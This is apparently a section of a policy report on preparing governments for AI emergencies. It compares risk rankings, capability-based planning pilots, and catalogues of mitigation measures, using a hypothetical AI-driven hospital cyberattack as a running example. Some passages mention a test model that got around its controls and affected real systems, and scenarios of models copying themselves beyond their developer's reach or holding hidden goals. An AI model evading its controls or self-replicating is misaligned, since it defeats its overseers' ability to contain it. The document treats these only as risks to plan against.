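Cyberattacks rank high in almost every assessment. They appear in the Safety Report, the UN panel's report and the Delphi study's top five. Qiao and colleagues put misuse and crime among the three most pressing areas of risk, along with false information and failures in critical systems. The UN panel also reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after it began using advanced models to look for them. Attackers can use the same skill to find bugs that nobody has fixed.

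Four sources all stress cyberattacks, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share people and source material. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose report cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the World Internet Conference study and is one of the Delphi study's many authors. The conference study also uses the Safety Report and the OECD's monitor.

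The methods' results differ most for catastrophes with few or no recorded cases. A ranking based on incident counts would put deepfake fraud far above loss of control. The Delphi experts gave misalignment roughly a one-in-six chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, while the UN panel gave no number. Qiao and colleagues say the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests and expert opinion, with limited real-world exposure.

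The absence of a catastrophe so far does little to show which of these views is right. If a catastrophe has the same chance, *p*, of happening each year, the probability of four years without one is (1 − *p*)^4. That is 81% if *p* is 5% and 98% if *p* is 0.5%. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore likely in either case, even though the annual risk is ten times higher in the first.

Near misses are more informative than incident counts. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases in which models under test had affected real outside systems. OpenAI's model got around its controls, while Anthropic had set up the test environments wrongly. These events would be invisible on a chart of 4,600 records, but they are probably the year's most important records for anyone planning for loss of control, because they show some of the early steps towards it happening outside a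 simulation.

Biological weapons are even harder to assess. The Delphi study put them in the same category as malware and autonomous weapons, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% is about pathogens. The UN panel acknowledges that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood, which seems the fairest summary. That is a reason to keep the risk on the list, note how weak the evidence is, and look for more.

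### Four situations, four priorities

Because the probabilities are missing, Qiao and colleagues sort situations by urgency and potential consequences. The consequences depend on how many people a harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could undo it. Combining urgency and consequences gives four typical situations, shown here with an example of each.

| Situation | Example | Priority |
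|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with fairly local effects | Scammers clone voices to steal money | Respond quickly, warn others and contain the harm |
| Slow, with widespread effects | AI changes which jobs are open to young people | Monitor for a long time and adjust early |
| Urgent, with widespread effects that are hard to reverse | A model could copy itself beyond its developer's reach | Test before release and keep ways to intervene |
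| Less urgent, with local effects that are easy to correct | A chatbot gives a wrong answer that a clerk catches | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

The jobs example shows why slow risks need their own treatment. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. It could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in how firms hire. An emergency team would have no role in such a gradual decline, but a labour ministry that had tracked the figures from the start could adjust its training programmes.

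This sorting is more useful to a planner than a ranking because it matches each situation with a kind of action. It also avoids treating a whole field such as "cyber" as one risk. But a danger can move from one row to another. The hospital attack begins as an urgent, fairly local problem. If the agent goes on to attack software that hospitals use in 60 countries and also destroys the backups, the attack belongs with the widespread and hard-to-reverse dangers, and it is too late to test the model before release.

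A planner should therefore ask what could move a danger from one row to another, and how quickly. Qiao and colleagues accept that dangers move between rows as capabilities spread and safeguards improve, and recommend regular reviews. For dangers that could move quickly, it may be safer to plan for the worse row from the start.

### A slow process and a fast one

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed dividing the assessment of AI risks between the UN and a separate body. Their paper came from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. As summarised in *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, the UN would run a broad process to build agreement among governments, even if this took longer. The separate body would assess the extreme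 risks of powerful AI on a shorter schedule and feed its findings into the UN's work.

The main reason for splitting the work is speed. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, took nearly a decade to set up and another two years to publish its first report, while some people in the industry expected human-level AI within three years. A process that has to cover labour, culture, copyright and security, and satisfy every government, will struggle to keep up. But governments that had no part in a small expert group may see no reason to accept its warnings, so Pouget and colleagues wanted both the small group and the broader process. They considered the OECD, the network of government AI safety institutes and the International Science Council as hosts for the faster body, and found that none was clearly the best choice.

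A similar arrangement now exists, though it doesn't follow the proposal exactly. The General Assembly set up the UN panel in 2025, and the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, so the slow process has moved much faster than the IPCC did. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The Safety Report, which concentrates on general-purpose AI and has appeared about once a year, covers much of what the faster process was meant to do.

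Annual reporting may still be too slow. Anthropic disclosed the first of its test incidents on 30 July, four weeks after the UN panel published its report and almost six months after the Safety Report. The panel can issue short briefs between its annual reports, which would help. The topics it has named so far include the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control.

The link between science and policy is also weak. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Finlay complain that scientists and diplomats work separately, with no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal channel from the panel to the Global Dialogue set up before the next meeting.

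Another option would leave more work to governments. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a system in which countries collect and analyse their own data within a UN framework, and the UN collates the results and asks follow-up questions. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks this way. A similar system for AI would be cheap and could reveal incidents that never reach the press. But the United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so many national reports might contain very little information.

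### What a planner needs from this stage

Even a perfect ranking would leave out most of what the next stage of preparation requires. Some of the entries are not events. "Competitive dynamics", for example, ties for first place in the Delphi study, but it is a condition that makes accidents more likely rather than an incident a team can respond to, so it belongs in the plan as a cause.

Other entries are too broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both the hospital attack and the deliberate release of a pathogen that somebody designed with AI help. They share a rank, but a planner who writes down how each would unfold gets two very different descriptions:

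| | Hospital attack | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of events | Criminals rent a model; an agent finds a flaw, enters hospital networks and locks records | Someone gets design help from a model, obtains materials, makes the pathogen and releases it |
| Warning signs | Suspicious account activity; the same code in two hospitals | Suspicious requests to models or suppliers; unexplained clusters of illness |
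| Speed | Hours to days | Possibly months of preparation, then weeks of spread |
| Reach | Every hospital that uses the software | Potentially every country |
| Reversibility | Staff can restore records from good backups, but cannot undo deaths from delayed care | Health workers can slow the spread, but cannot undo deaths or recall the pathogen |

The chain of events matters most, because someone might intervene at each step. The planner should name the organisation that controls each step, such as the developer, the cloud company or the laboratory supplier. The planner should also mark which steps have already happened, which ones researchers have seen only in tests, and which ones are guesses.

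Someone also needs to be responsible for reporting warning signs. An odd pattern of requests is no use as a warning if only the developer can see it and has no reason to tell anyone. How fast a threat spreads determines how much time there is to respond. If an attack spreads in six hours, a plan that starts with a meeting of ministers the next morning will fail.

Planners use a risk's reach to decide which other countries to call, and its reversibility to judge how long the government can wait for better information. If staff can restore the records, officials can hold off on a drastic step until they know more. But if the harm is permanent, they may have to act on weak evidence and accept that they will sometimes shut down a harmless system.

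## Working out what responders must be able to do

Once planners have written down how an emergency would unfold, they can go through it step by step and ask what someone would have to do to stop it or limit the damage. If they do this for enough different emergencies, some needs will keep coming up, and those are good candidates for early spending. Planners don't have to decide first which emergency is most likely. This is the idea behind capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners have used for more than twenty years.

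Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI in a small pilot in the summer of 2026. They collected a library of scenarios, listed things a government might need to be able to do, rated each one against each scenario, and applied simple rules to pick out the most valuable. This produces a list of what governments need, but it doesn't show what any particular government already has.

### Choosing emergencies that differ

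A scenario library is a set of possible emergencies that planners choose because they differ from one another. The AI library covers four classes of threat: loss of control, biological threats, cyber threats, and power concentration, in which AI leaves a few people or organisations with far too much power. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with a clear starting event or tangible harm, because it is easier to see when such a crisis has begun and where someone could step in.

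Within each class they chose three two-way distinctions, which they call axes, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun to improve itself repeatedly |
| Power concentration | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | The actor is or is not authorised to use the AI this way | AI acts alone or a human approves the action |
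| Biology | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised | Concentrated or widespread access |
| Cyber | Intended or unintended | Concentrated or widespread access | AI acts alone or a human approves |

In the hospital attack, the criminals intend the harm and the agent acts alone. Access is concentrated if they rent the model from its developer, and widespread if they download an open-weight one. If the harm were unintended, the scenario would be an accident, such as a company's security-testing agent straying into real hospital networks. The company would probably be eager to help, so responders would need a quick way to reach its engineers more than they would need detectives.

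Four classes of eight scenarios should make 32, but Mengesha and colleagues give the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to be empty. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the most severe. That is reasonable in a study of extreme risks, but it fills the library with disasters that make drastic measures look worthwhile.

### A function and a target

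Each capability in the pilot pairs a function with the target it acts on. "Contain × compute", for example, means cutting off the computing power that an AI system runs on. "Contain × deployment" means cutting off or restricting a system that people are already using. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 of these pairs. They took four targets from earlier research on AI governance and added seven that responders might need to act on in a crisis.

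The format forces planners to be specific. If a ministry promises to contain compute, people can ask whose computers it means and who would give the order, whereas nobody can say whether a promise to "improve cyber resilience" has been kept. Before scoring anything, the raters write down what the pair would mean in the scenario. In the hospital attack, containing compute would mean getting the cloud company in country B to stop the machines that the agent runs on.

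### Rating each pair

The raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which Mengesha and colleagues call gates, and then score effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. They also score each scenario once for severity.

| Criterion | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Yes or no | The scenario creates a need for the capability |
| Deployable (D) | Yes or no | A competent government could use it in time without specific preparation |
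| Necessary (N) | Yes or no | Nothing realistic could replace it, so the response fails without it or without measures that depend on it |
| Effectiveness (E) | 1 to 3 | From no noticeable difference (1) to changing the course of the crisis (3) |
| Side effects (X) | 1 to 3 | From money and effort only (1) to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the danger (3) |
| Severity (S) | 1 to 3 | National or systemic (1), global catastrophe (2), threat to humanity's existence (3) |

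If a capability is not applicable, the raters leave its other criteria blank. They give their reasons before their scores, and they use coarse scales because ratings from a handful of people cannot support finer distinctions.

Timing complicates the ratings, since an order that would stop the hospital attack in its third hour may be useless on the second day. The raters divide each scenario into points in time and look for the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government with the capability would know and agree that it should use it now, and the action can reach its target. Suppose hospitals in country C lose their records at hour 2, but nobody traces the attack to rented machines in country B until hour 10. The raters would judge the shutdown as if it happened at hour 10.

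To assess deployability, they look at a later point, the last one before the action becomes less effective or more harmful, because a government that has not prepared needs time to improvise. For example, if the agent will break into a second country's hospitals at hour 20, they ask whether an unprepared government could get the machines stopped just before then. It could not if its lawyers would need three days to find the right legal power.

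Capabilities also depend on one another. When the raters judge one, they assume that the earlier capabilities it relies on are missing and the later ones it leads to are in place. For the shutdown, they would assume that nobody had set up special monitoring to give early warning, but that technicians were ready to restore services afterwards.

### Two rules, two rankings

With the ratings complete, a government can apply whichever decision rule fits its aims. A "no-regret" rule looks for capabilities that are useful in many futures and do no severe harm:

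no-regret score = number of scenarios in which A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

An "insurance" rule looks for capabilities that nothing else can replace in the worst emergencies:

insurance score = number of scenarios in which N = yes, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2

The two rules can give very different answers. The ratings below are invented. Every entry has A = yes except the one marked "not applicable", and N appears only where the capability is necessary.

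| Capability | Hospital attack (S = 1) | Payments outage (S = 1) | Attack on power grids worldwide (S = 2) | Self-copying model (S = 3) | No-regret score | Insurance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bring the responsible agencies together | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | N, E2, X1 | 4 | 1 |
| Restore services from backups | N, E3, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E1, X1 | 3 | 0 |
| Shut down rented computers | E2, X2 | Not applicable | N, E3, X3 | N, E3, X3 | 1 | 2 |

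Bringing the agencies together helps in every scenario and takes only time and effort. Backups are vital to the hospitals but don't help against a model that is copying itself. Shutting down rented computers would change the course of the two worst emergencies, but a shutdown large enough to do that would also cut off businesses and hospitals that were in no danger, so its side effects score 3.

A government that follows the no-regret rule would leave the shutdown power until last. One that follows the insurance rule would put the shutdown power first and give no weight to the backups, even though they could save the most lives in the hospital attack. I would be wary of any government that used only one of these rules.

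The severity cut-off matters too. Mengesha and colleagues define insurance with S ≥ 2, but the "worst-case" column in their results counts only scenarios with S = 3. In the example, the stricter cut-off would leave the shutdown power and the arrangements for bringing agencies together tied at one scenario each.

Neither rule accounts for deployability, so a capability with a high score is worth having but may not need funding. For example, if officials could already get every agency on a call within an hour, they would have little to buy. To decide what to build in advance, planners could apply the same rules but count only scenarios where D = no.

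### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and they rated each at most twice. They judged that 12 of the 13 need advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was larger for loss of control (62%) and power concentration (57%) than for biology (38%) and cyber (36%). This difference is plausible, since governments already have health agencies and cyber teams they could redirect.

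In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them may be no better able to respond than a government with none. The biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities, and one power-concentration scenario, about winning a race to build human-level AI, had none. Either the list is missing a capability that would help in that scenario, or the problem is not one for emergency responders.

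Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked highest under most of the five rules tested. The main exception was a rule that counts only decisive effects (E = 3) without severe side effects. Under that rule, containing a deployed system ranked first, qualifying in 32% of the 28 scenarios (about nine), while mobilising institutions qualified in 4% (about one).

The existential scenarios required only a few capabilities beyond those needed for the global catastrophes, namely the ability to contain compute, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government that wanted to prepare for the worst cases would therefore know roughly which extra capabilities to fund.

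Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with coordination, because it is cheap and does well under most rules. Governments could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check whether it has working relationships with AI companies, their suppliers and foreign regulators.

### Would other raters agree?

Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative, which seems right. Four of the five authors built the library and also did the rating, so the scores reflect the views of a small group. Only seven scenarios count as existential, so changing the result for one of them would move a capability's worst-case score by 14 percentage points. The team had not coded the cyber scenarios for severity, which makes any insurance ranking for that class premature.

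More raters would help, but the full table has 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs, and each pair requires several judgements. Mengesha and colleagues also tried using language models as raters. The models could rate the pairs quickly, but someone would first have to check their ratings against those of experts.

The agreement between the rules is also weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five use the same test of effectiveness, E ≥ 2. A capability that passes this test in many scenarios has an advantage under all four. Only the rule that requires a decisive effect changes the order.

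The assumption about dependencies probably favours coordination as well. Coordination comes early in a response, so the raters assume that the agencies involved will have the means to act. For containment, they assume that earlier steps such as detection are missing. A country with an excellent crisis committee but no way to stop a machine would get much less from the committee than the coordination rating suggests.

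The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical capabilities*, however, provides some independent support for coordination. In its case studies of past emergencies, some responses suffered because planners had overlooked relevant organisations or because the links between organisations were too weak at the start. Naming a lead agency is also easy enough that a government can do it without waiting for better ratings, but there is a danger that the government will then do nothing more.

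The finding that 12 capabilities are indispensable should be treated with more caution. Each capability is classed as either necessary or not, but real responses often succeed in part. A government that can stop only half the copies of a runaway model might achieve nothing, or it might give other countries an extra week to act. The definition also counts a capability as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it, so a single chain of dependent steps can add several capabilities to the total.

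Finally, the pilot used "deployable" to mean deployable by a hypothetical, generally competent government, and did not audit any real one. Every country may need to be able to stop rented machines, but a country that hosts the data centres can send an inspector, while its neighbour can only ask the host to act. Each country would have to compare the list with its own staff, laws and equipment.

### The American list of 37

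In the 2000s, the United States used scenarios to develop a national list of the capabilities responders need. It began with the 15 planning scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues criticise, which covered an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic as well as the 12 terrorist attacks. GAO's *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve* (2005), a review by the US government's auditors, describes what the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did next. Officials listed the tasks each scenario would require and removed duplicates, which left more than 1,600. They then grouped about 300 critical tasks into 36 capabilities. DHS's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) has 37, including search and rescue, laboratory testing and mass evacuation.

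Some state and local officials objected to how many of the scenarios involved terrorism. DHS answered that the scenarios were not predictions, and that the country had less experience with terrorist attacks than with natural disasters. The council that wrote the scenarios had left out floods and industrial accidents because responders already had well-tested ways of handling them, or because another scenario covered the same needs.

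Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, but the resulting list of capabilities was less skewed towards terrorism. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities served natural and accidental disasters as well as terrorist attacks. The exceptions included all the prevention capabilities, which focused on terrorism. GAO did not assess whether the scenarios were the right ones.

One reason may be that DHS was using the scenarios to find out which capabilities the country needed at all, so a twelfth terrorist attack scenario added little. Ranking capabilities by counting scenarios depends much more on the mix of scenarios. Four of the 15 American scenarios were chemical attacks. Under a no-regret count, decontamination equipment could score four on those alone, while something useful only after an earthquake could score at most one. Since Mengesha and colleagues rank by counting, they have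 to be more careful about near-duplicate scenarios than DHS did.

The American list also includes performance targets, which the AI pilot lacks. For example, when officials order people to stay indoors, the people affected should hear about it within 15 minutes. A planner could write a similar target for the hospital attack, such as stopping the rented machines within two hours of a verified request. Without such a target, a government that needs two hours and one that needs two weeks could both say they have the capability.

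Checking whether the country met its targets proved harder than writing them. In 2008, DHS was still setting up a way to measure national preparedness against the list and had not finished an inventory of federal response capabilities, according to GAO's testimony *Emergency Management*. The government later replaced the list, and the *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* shows where each of the 37 items went in the new system. GAO's *Additional Actions Needed to Address Gaps in the Nation's Emergency Management Capabilities* (2020) found that this system and its grants had helped build some capabilities but that gaps remained.

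### Britain's 23 response capabilities

The UK's National Capabilities Assessment looks at what the government can already do. The Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), says that the 2026 assessment compared all 23 national response capabilities with the reasonable worst-case scenarios that the government uses for planning. For the first time, a dedicated team also set out to challenge the assessment's findings (known as red-teaming).

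The AI pilot leaves out this kind of check on a real government. But the assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot see how well the 23 capabilities performed or whether any of them would help to stop an AI model. The Cabinet Office says only that the government is acting on the "systemic findings". Britain classes AI as a chronic risk, so the worst-case scenarios may barely include it.

Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless consider the assessment Britain's only existing route for preparing for acute AI emergencies, and suggest adding AI scenarios to it. They also point out that no public body is responsible for working out which AI capabilities departments collectively need. This gap is serious because each department could assess its own part of the hospital attack and find nothing wrong, without anyone noticing that none of them had the power to contact a foreign cloud company.

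Local responders have a separate assessment, which has covered emergencies including cyber attacks and telecoms failures. In the hospital attack, local teams would be moving patients long before ministers met. The UK Government acknowledged in its July 2025 action plan that it had no common method for measuring national resilience as a whole. Good results in both assessments would therefore not show that the national and local arrangements work together.

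### Testing the list against five futures

Planners can also ask whether a capability would still be useful if AI developed differently than they expect. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for this purpose. They differ in how capable AI is, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. The office doesn't estimate how likely each one is. It assumes no new action by the UK government, so planners can add their own policies and see what changes.

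The method resembles the one behind the AI emergency library. For the 2023 original, officials combined five uncertainties, each with two extremes, into 32 possible worlds. They removed those that made no sense, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 edition still has five worlds but separates job losses from adoption, which makes six uncertainties. The last column below applies each world to the hospital attack.

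| World in 2030 | Main features | What it could mean for the hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI progress slows, and defences mostly keep pace with attackers | Fast patching prevents many such attacks |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but open-weight models nearly match closed ones and attackers generally outpace defenders | Closing an account achieves little, because the criminals can run their own model |
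| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, and allies share safety standards | Foreign authorities are more likely to help |
| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work, and the UK depends more on the United States | The response depends heavily on American companies |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and systems with hidden goals control critical services | Shutting a system down could take the hospitals down with it |

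In the Open Frontier scenario, suspending an account mostly fails but stopping rented machines can still work, so planners should list the two as separate capabilities. In the Take-Off scenario, responders would also need to keep hospitals running after someone switches off the AI those hospitals rely on.

Mengesha and colleagues compared their library of scenarios with these worlds and found that every scenario could occur in at least two of the five. They take this as evidence that the resulting needs do not depend on one view of the future. The evidence is fairly weak because a scenario could pass this test and still be impossible in three of the worlds, and because the researchers did the coding themselves in a first pass. They accept that most of their scenarios fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so a government that expects slow progress might want to add some less dramatic emergencies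 before it counts the needs.

Scenarios for AI emergencies probably need revising more often than every three years. The Government Office for Science rewrote its scenarios after three years because AI, investment and geopolitics had changed so much. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to agree in advance which developments would make them revise a library of AI emergencies. They criticise the American system for relying on its mid-2000s scenarios long after the threats had changed.

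## Cataloguing candidate responses

Once planners know what responders must be able to do, they need to find measures that would make it possible. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed hundreds of measures, scattered across reports, standards and draft laws. A catalogue puts these candidate responses in one place and describes them in the same way, so that planners can compare them before anyone decides which to adopt.

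*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects 831 measures from 13 documents. It is a useful starting point, but a health ministry preparing for the hospital attack would find few measures it could carry out itself.

### How MIT built its catalogue

The researchers first chose 13 documents as sources, without a systematic search. They started from documents they already knew, followed up the references, and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations. The 13 documents date from 2023 to 2025 and come mostly from the United States, the UK and the EU. They include British government guidance for AI developers, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California bill. The researchers left out anything not in English and did not look for measures specific to one sector,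 such as healthcare.

They then extracted from each document every action that would make a risk less likely or less harmful, recording its name and a description. They had planned to leave much of this to AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the project, explains that the AI assistants missed some measures, combined separate ones and occasionally made one up, so the researchers checked the whole database against the documents by hand.

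Next, a cataloguer should merge duplicates, which MIT seems not to have done. Saeri and colleagues call the 831 measures distinct, but their counts for the 13 documents add up to exactly 831, so a measure that appears in three documents has probably been counted three times. Two documents, the British guidance and a profile from the US standards agency NIST, supply 373 of the entries, or 45%.

Entries are hard to merge because their names are a poor guide to what they cover. "Red teaming", for example, can mean many kinds of test, for different threats, and there is little agreement on who should do it. A sensible rule is to merge two entries only if the same kind of actor does the same thing to the same target. A developer switching off its own model and a government ordering the developer to do so should stay separate entries, since the government needs a legal power that the developer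 doesn't.

The researchers tried sorting the measures by stage of risk management, by stage in an AI system's life, by who acts, by the risk addressed, and by whether the measure changes the technology or people's behaviour. Combining the system's life stages with the split between technology and behaviour fit the most measures. After three rounds of revision they had four categories and 23 subcategories, which covered all but 16 measures. Those 16 included "avoiding hype" and "safety culture". An emergency planner would probably do better to sort by who acts, and can re-sort the same entries that way.

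The last step is to record the evidence for each measure. The MIT database links its entries to their sources. Its most important gap for planners is that Saeri and colleagues did not assess how well the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another.

### What the 831 measures are

| Category | Measures | Share | Largest subcategories |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), monitoring after release (50) |
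| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38), security of models and infrastructure (32) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

"Risk management" appears in all 13 documents, but the term covers activities as different as reviewing a laboratory's safety framework and making checks before buying an AI system. As the MIT AI Risk Initiative points out, an organisation could do almost anything about AI risk and claim to be practising risk management.

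Five subcategories each account for only about 1% of the measures: protections against conflicts of interest (8 measures), releasing systems in stages (8), model alignment (9), whistleblower protection (10) and managing environmental impact (11). Alignment means training models to follow human values and intentions. The MIT researchers were struck by how rarely it came up, given how much it matters for catastrophic risks.

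The incident response and recovery subcategory, which an emergency planner needs most, has 30 measures, just under 4% of the total. They include response plans, emergency shutdown procedures, ways to contain a model, and drills. Four of the 13 documents propose none of these measures.

MIT planned to follow the scan with a systematic review but has not yet published a larger edition. Its public database, *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, still held the same 831 measures in February 2026, and in August the MIT AI Risk Initiative described the taxonomy as preliminary. By then it had built a prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, that connects the measures to risks, incidents and governance documents. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), a related project from the MIT AI Risk Repository, classified more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks, actors and industries they cover. These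 classifications could help a planner find more sources, but someone would still have to extract the measures from the documents.

### What people did after real incidents

Planners can also build a catalogue from past responses to AI incidents. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each. They used an AI model to extract the responses reported in each article, and classified 6,893 entries. When another model checked a sample against the articles, 87% of the extracted statements were accurate. This accuracy is good enough to describe thousands of incidents, but planners should still read the article before relying on an entry.

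Many responses did not fit MIT's categories, so the researchers added four more, for restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action, financial remedies, and denial. They also added two subcategories, one for investigating incidents and one for training and support. These additions account for 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the database. Courts, police or regulators appear in a third to 45% of the classified entries.

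For example, after a data breach in 2023 exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, to temporarily stop processing Italians' data and to report within 20 days what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and then restored the service. A catalogue of things companies can do would include the block but probably not the order that led to it.

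News coverage probably inflates the share of legal action, because lawsuits are public and engineers' repairs usually aren't. Popchanovska and colleagues told the model to ignore anything done before the incident, so prevention hardly appears. They also recorded what articles reported without checking whether promised measures happened or helped.

Sorting the responses also required judgement. Two people who independently labelled 300 entries chose exactly the same labels for only 81 of them, so small differences between the categories mean little.

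### Catalogues for standards, research and resilience

Emergency planners need to adapt entries from catalogues written for other readers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is for people drafting technical standards, especially under the EU's AI Act. Each item has a title, a description and a type, which is either a source of risk, such as training data that is too large to filter properly, or a measure, such as restricting a model's web access during training. The text is in the public domain, so a standards body can paste it into a draft.

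The descriptions by Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately leave out when to use each measure. That suits a standards committee, which will debate the question itself, but a duty officer needs to know. The descriptions are also written from the viewpoint of a developer's safety engineers, and the list is not meant to be exhaustive. Gipiškis and colleagues mark measures as "experimental" if researchers don't yet know their drawbacks well, a practice worth copying. One such measure would make a model too expensive to retrain for malicious purposes.

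Research agendas give governments even less that they could act on immediately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries think scientists should work on. The 2025 edition had three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions show that prevention is not enough. For cyberattacks, its priorities include shared reporting of serious incidents and tools that help defenders patch software faster.

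Planners should treat much of this list as not yet available, but some measures already are. Casper and colleagues say researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were too weak to get the fixes adopted. More research on those measures would add little, so planners need to find someone to carry them out.

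The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers responses outside AI companies. It defines societal resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and gives examples of each. Hospitals could resist AI-aided cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb the shock by separating their networks, and recover by restoring records from offline backups. Governments could then adapt by rewarding better security and having victims report incidents.

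These examples come from experience with harms that didn't involve AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence of how well they work against harms from AI. Some are still likely to work. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but software that detects AI-generated content is not.

These catalogues share people and sources, as the risk assessments do. MIT's 13 documents include the Gipiškis catalogue, which supplied 83 measures, and the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, which supplied 26. Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, is the first author of another of the 13 documents. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, sits on the Singapore steering committee.

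### Avoid, defend or remedy

A long list of responses is easier to check for gaps if each response is matched to a step in the chain of events that leads to harm. Bernardi and colleagues divide this chain into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage.

Measures at the first two steps change which AI systems exist or who can get them. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the growing number of developers is a problem for these measures, which also block useful work. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less help to a medical student. The alternative, which they call adaptation, is to reduce the harm from AI while taking its capabilities and their spread as given. A country with no AI developers can often take only this kind of measure on its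 own.

Adaptation can take three forms:

- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- Defence makes it less likely that dangerous use succeeds in causing the initial harm.
- Remedy limits the damage after the initial harm has happened.

In the hospital attack, suppose the initial harm is that doctors lose access to patient records. The measures might then look like this:

| Form | Measures for the hospital attack |
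|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements between countries to trace and prosecute attackers; checks on who rents large amounts of computing power |
| Defence | AI tools that find and patch flaws first; a network through which hospitals warn one another; separated networks |
| Remedy | Offline copies of records; backup power; repair drills; compensation for the costs of the attack |

The labels depend on which event the planner picks as the initial harm. If the planner picked the agent's entry into the hospital's network, separating the networks would count as remedy, because it limits what an intruder can do once inside. Bernardi and colleagues accept that the chain can be divided in several valid ways, but a catalogue has to use one of them throughout, or a planner may mistake a difference in labelling for a gap in defence.

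Catalogues also use the same terms differently. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for everything from avoidance to remedy, while in the Safety Report "adapt" covers only changes that make a society less vulnerable to future shocks. A ministry that combined the two lists by keyword would group different kinds of response together.

Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as an aid to brainstorming and do not claim that their example measures would work. The framework is useful for showing when a category has no measures in it. For example, if every measure against an attack falls under avoidance or defence, nobody has yet worked out how to help the patients if both fail.

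### How catalogues mislead

MIT's catalogue has 14 times as many measures for testing and auditing as for alignment. This ratio doesn't show their relative usefulness, because testing is easy to break down into small tasks, and a document that lists ten kinds of test adds ten entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative stresses that how often a measure appears need not reflect how important it is or how many organisations use it. Counting documents instead of entries would reduce the effect of splitting tests into separate entries, but it would still show how popular a measure is rather than how useful.

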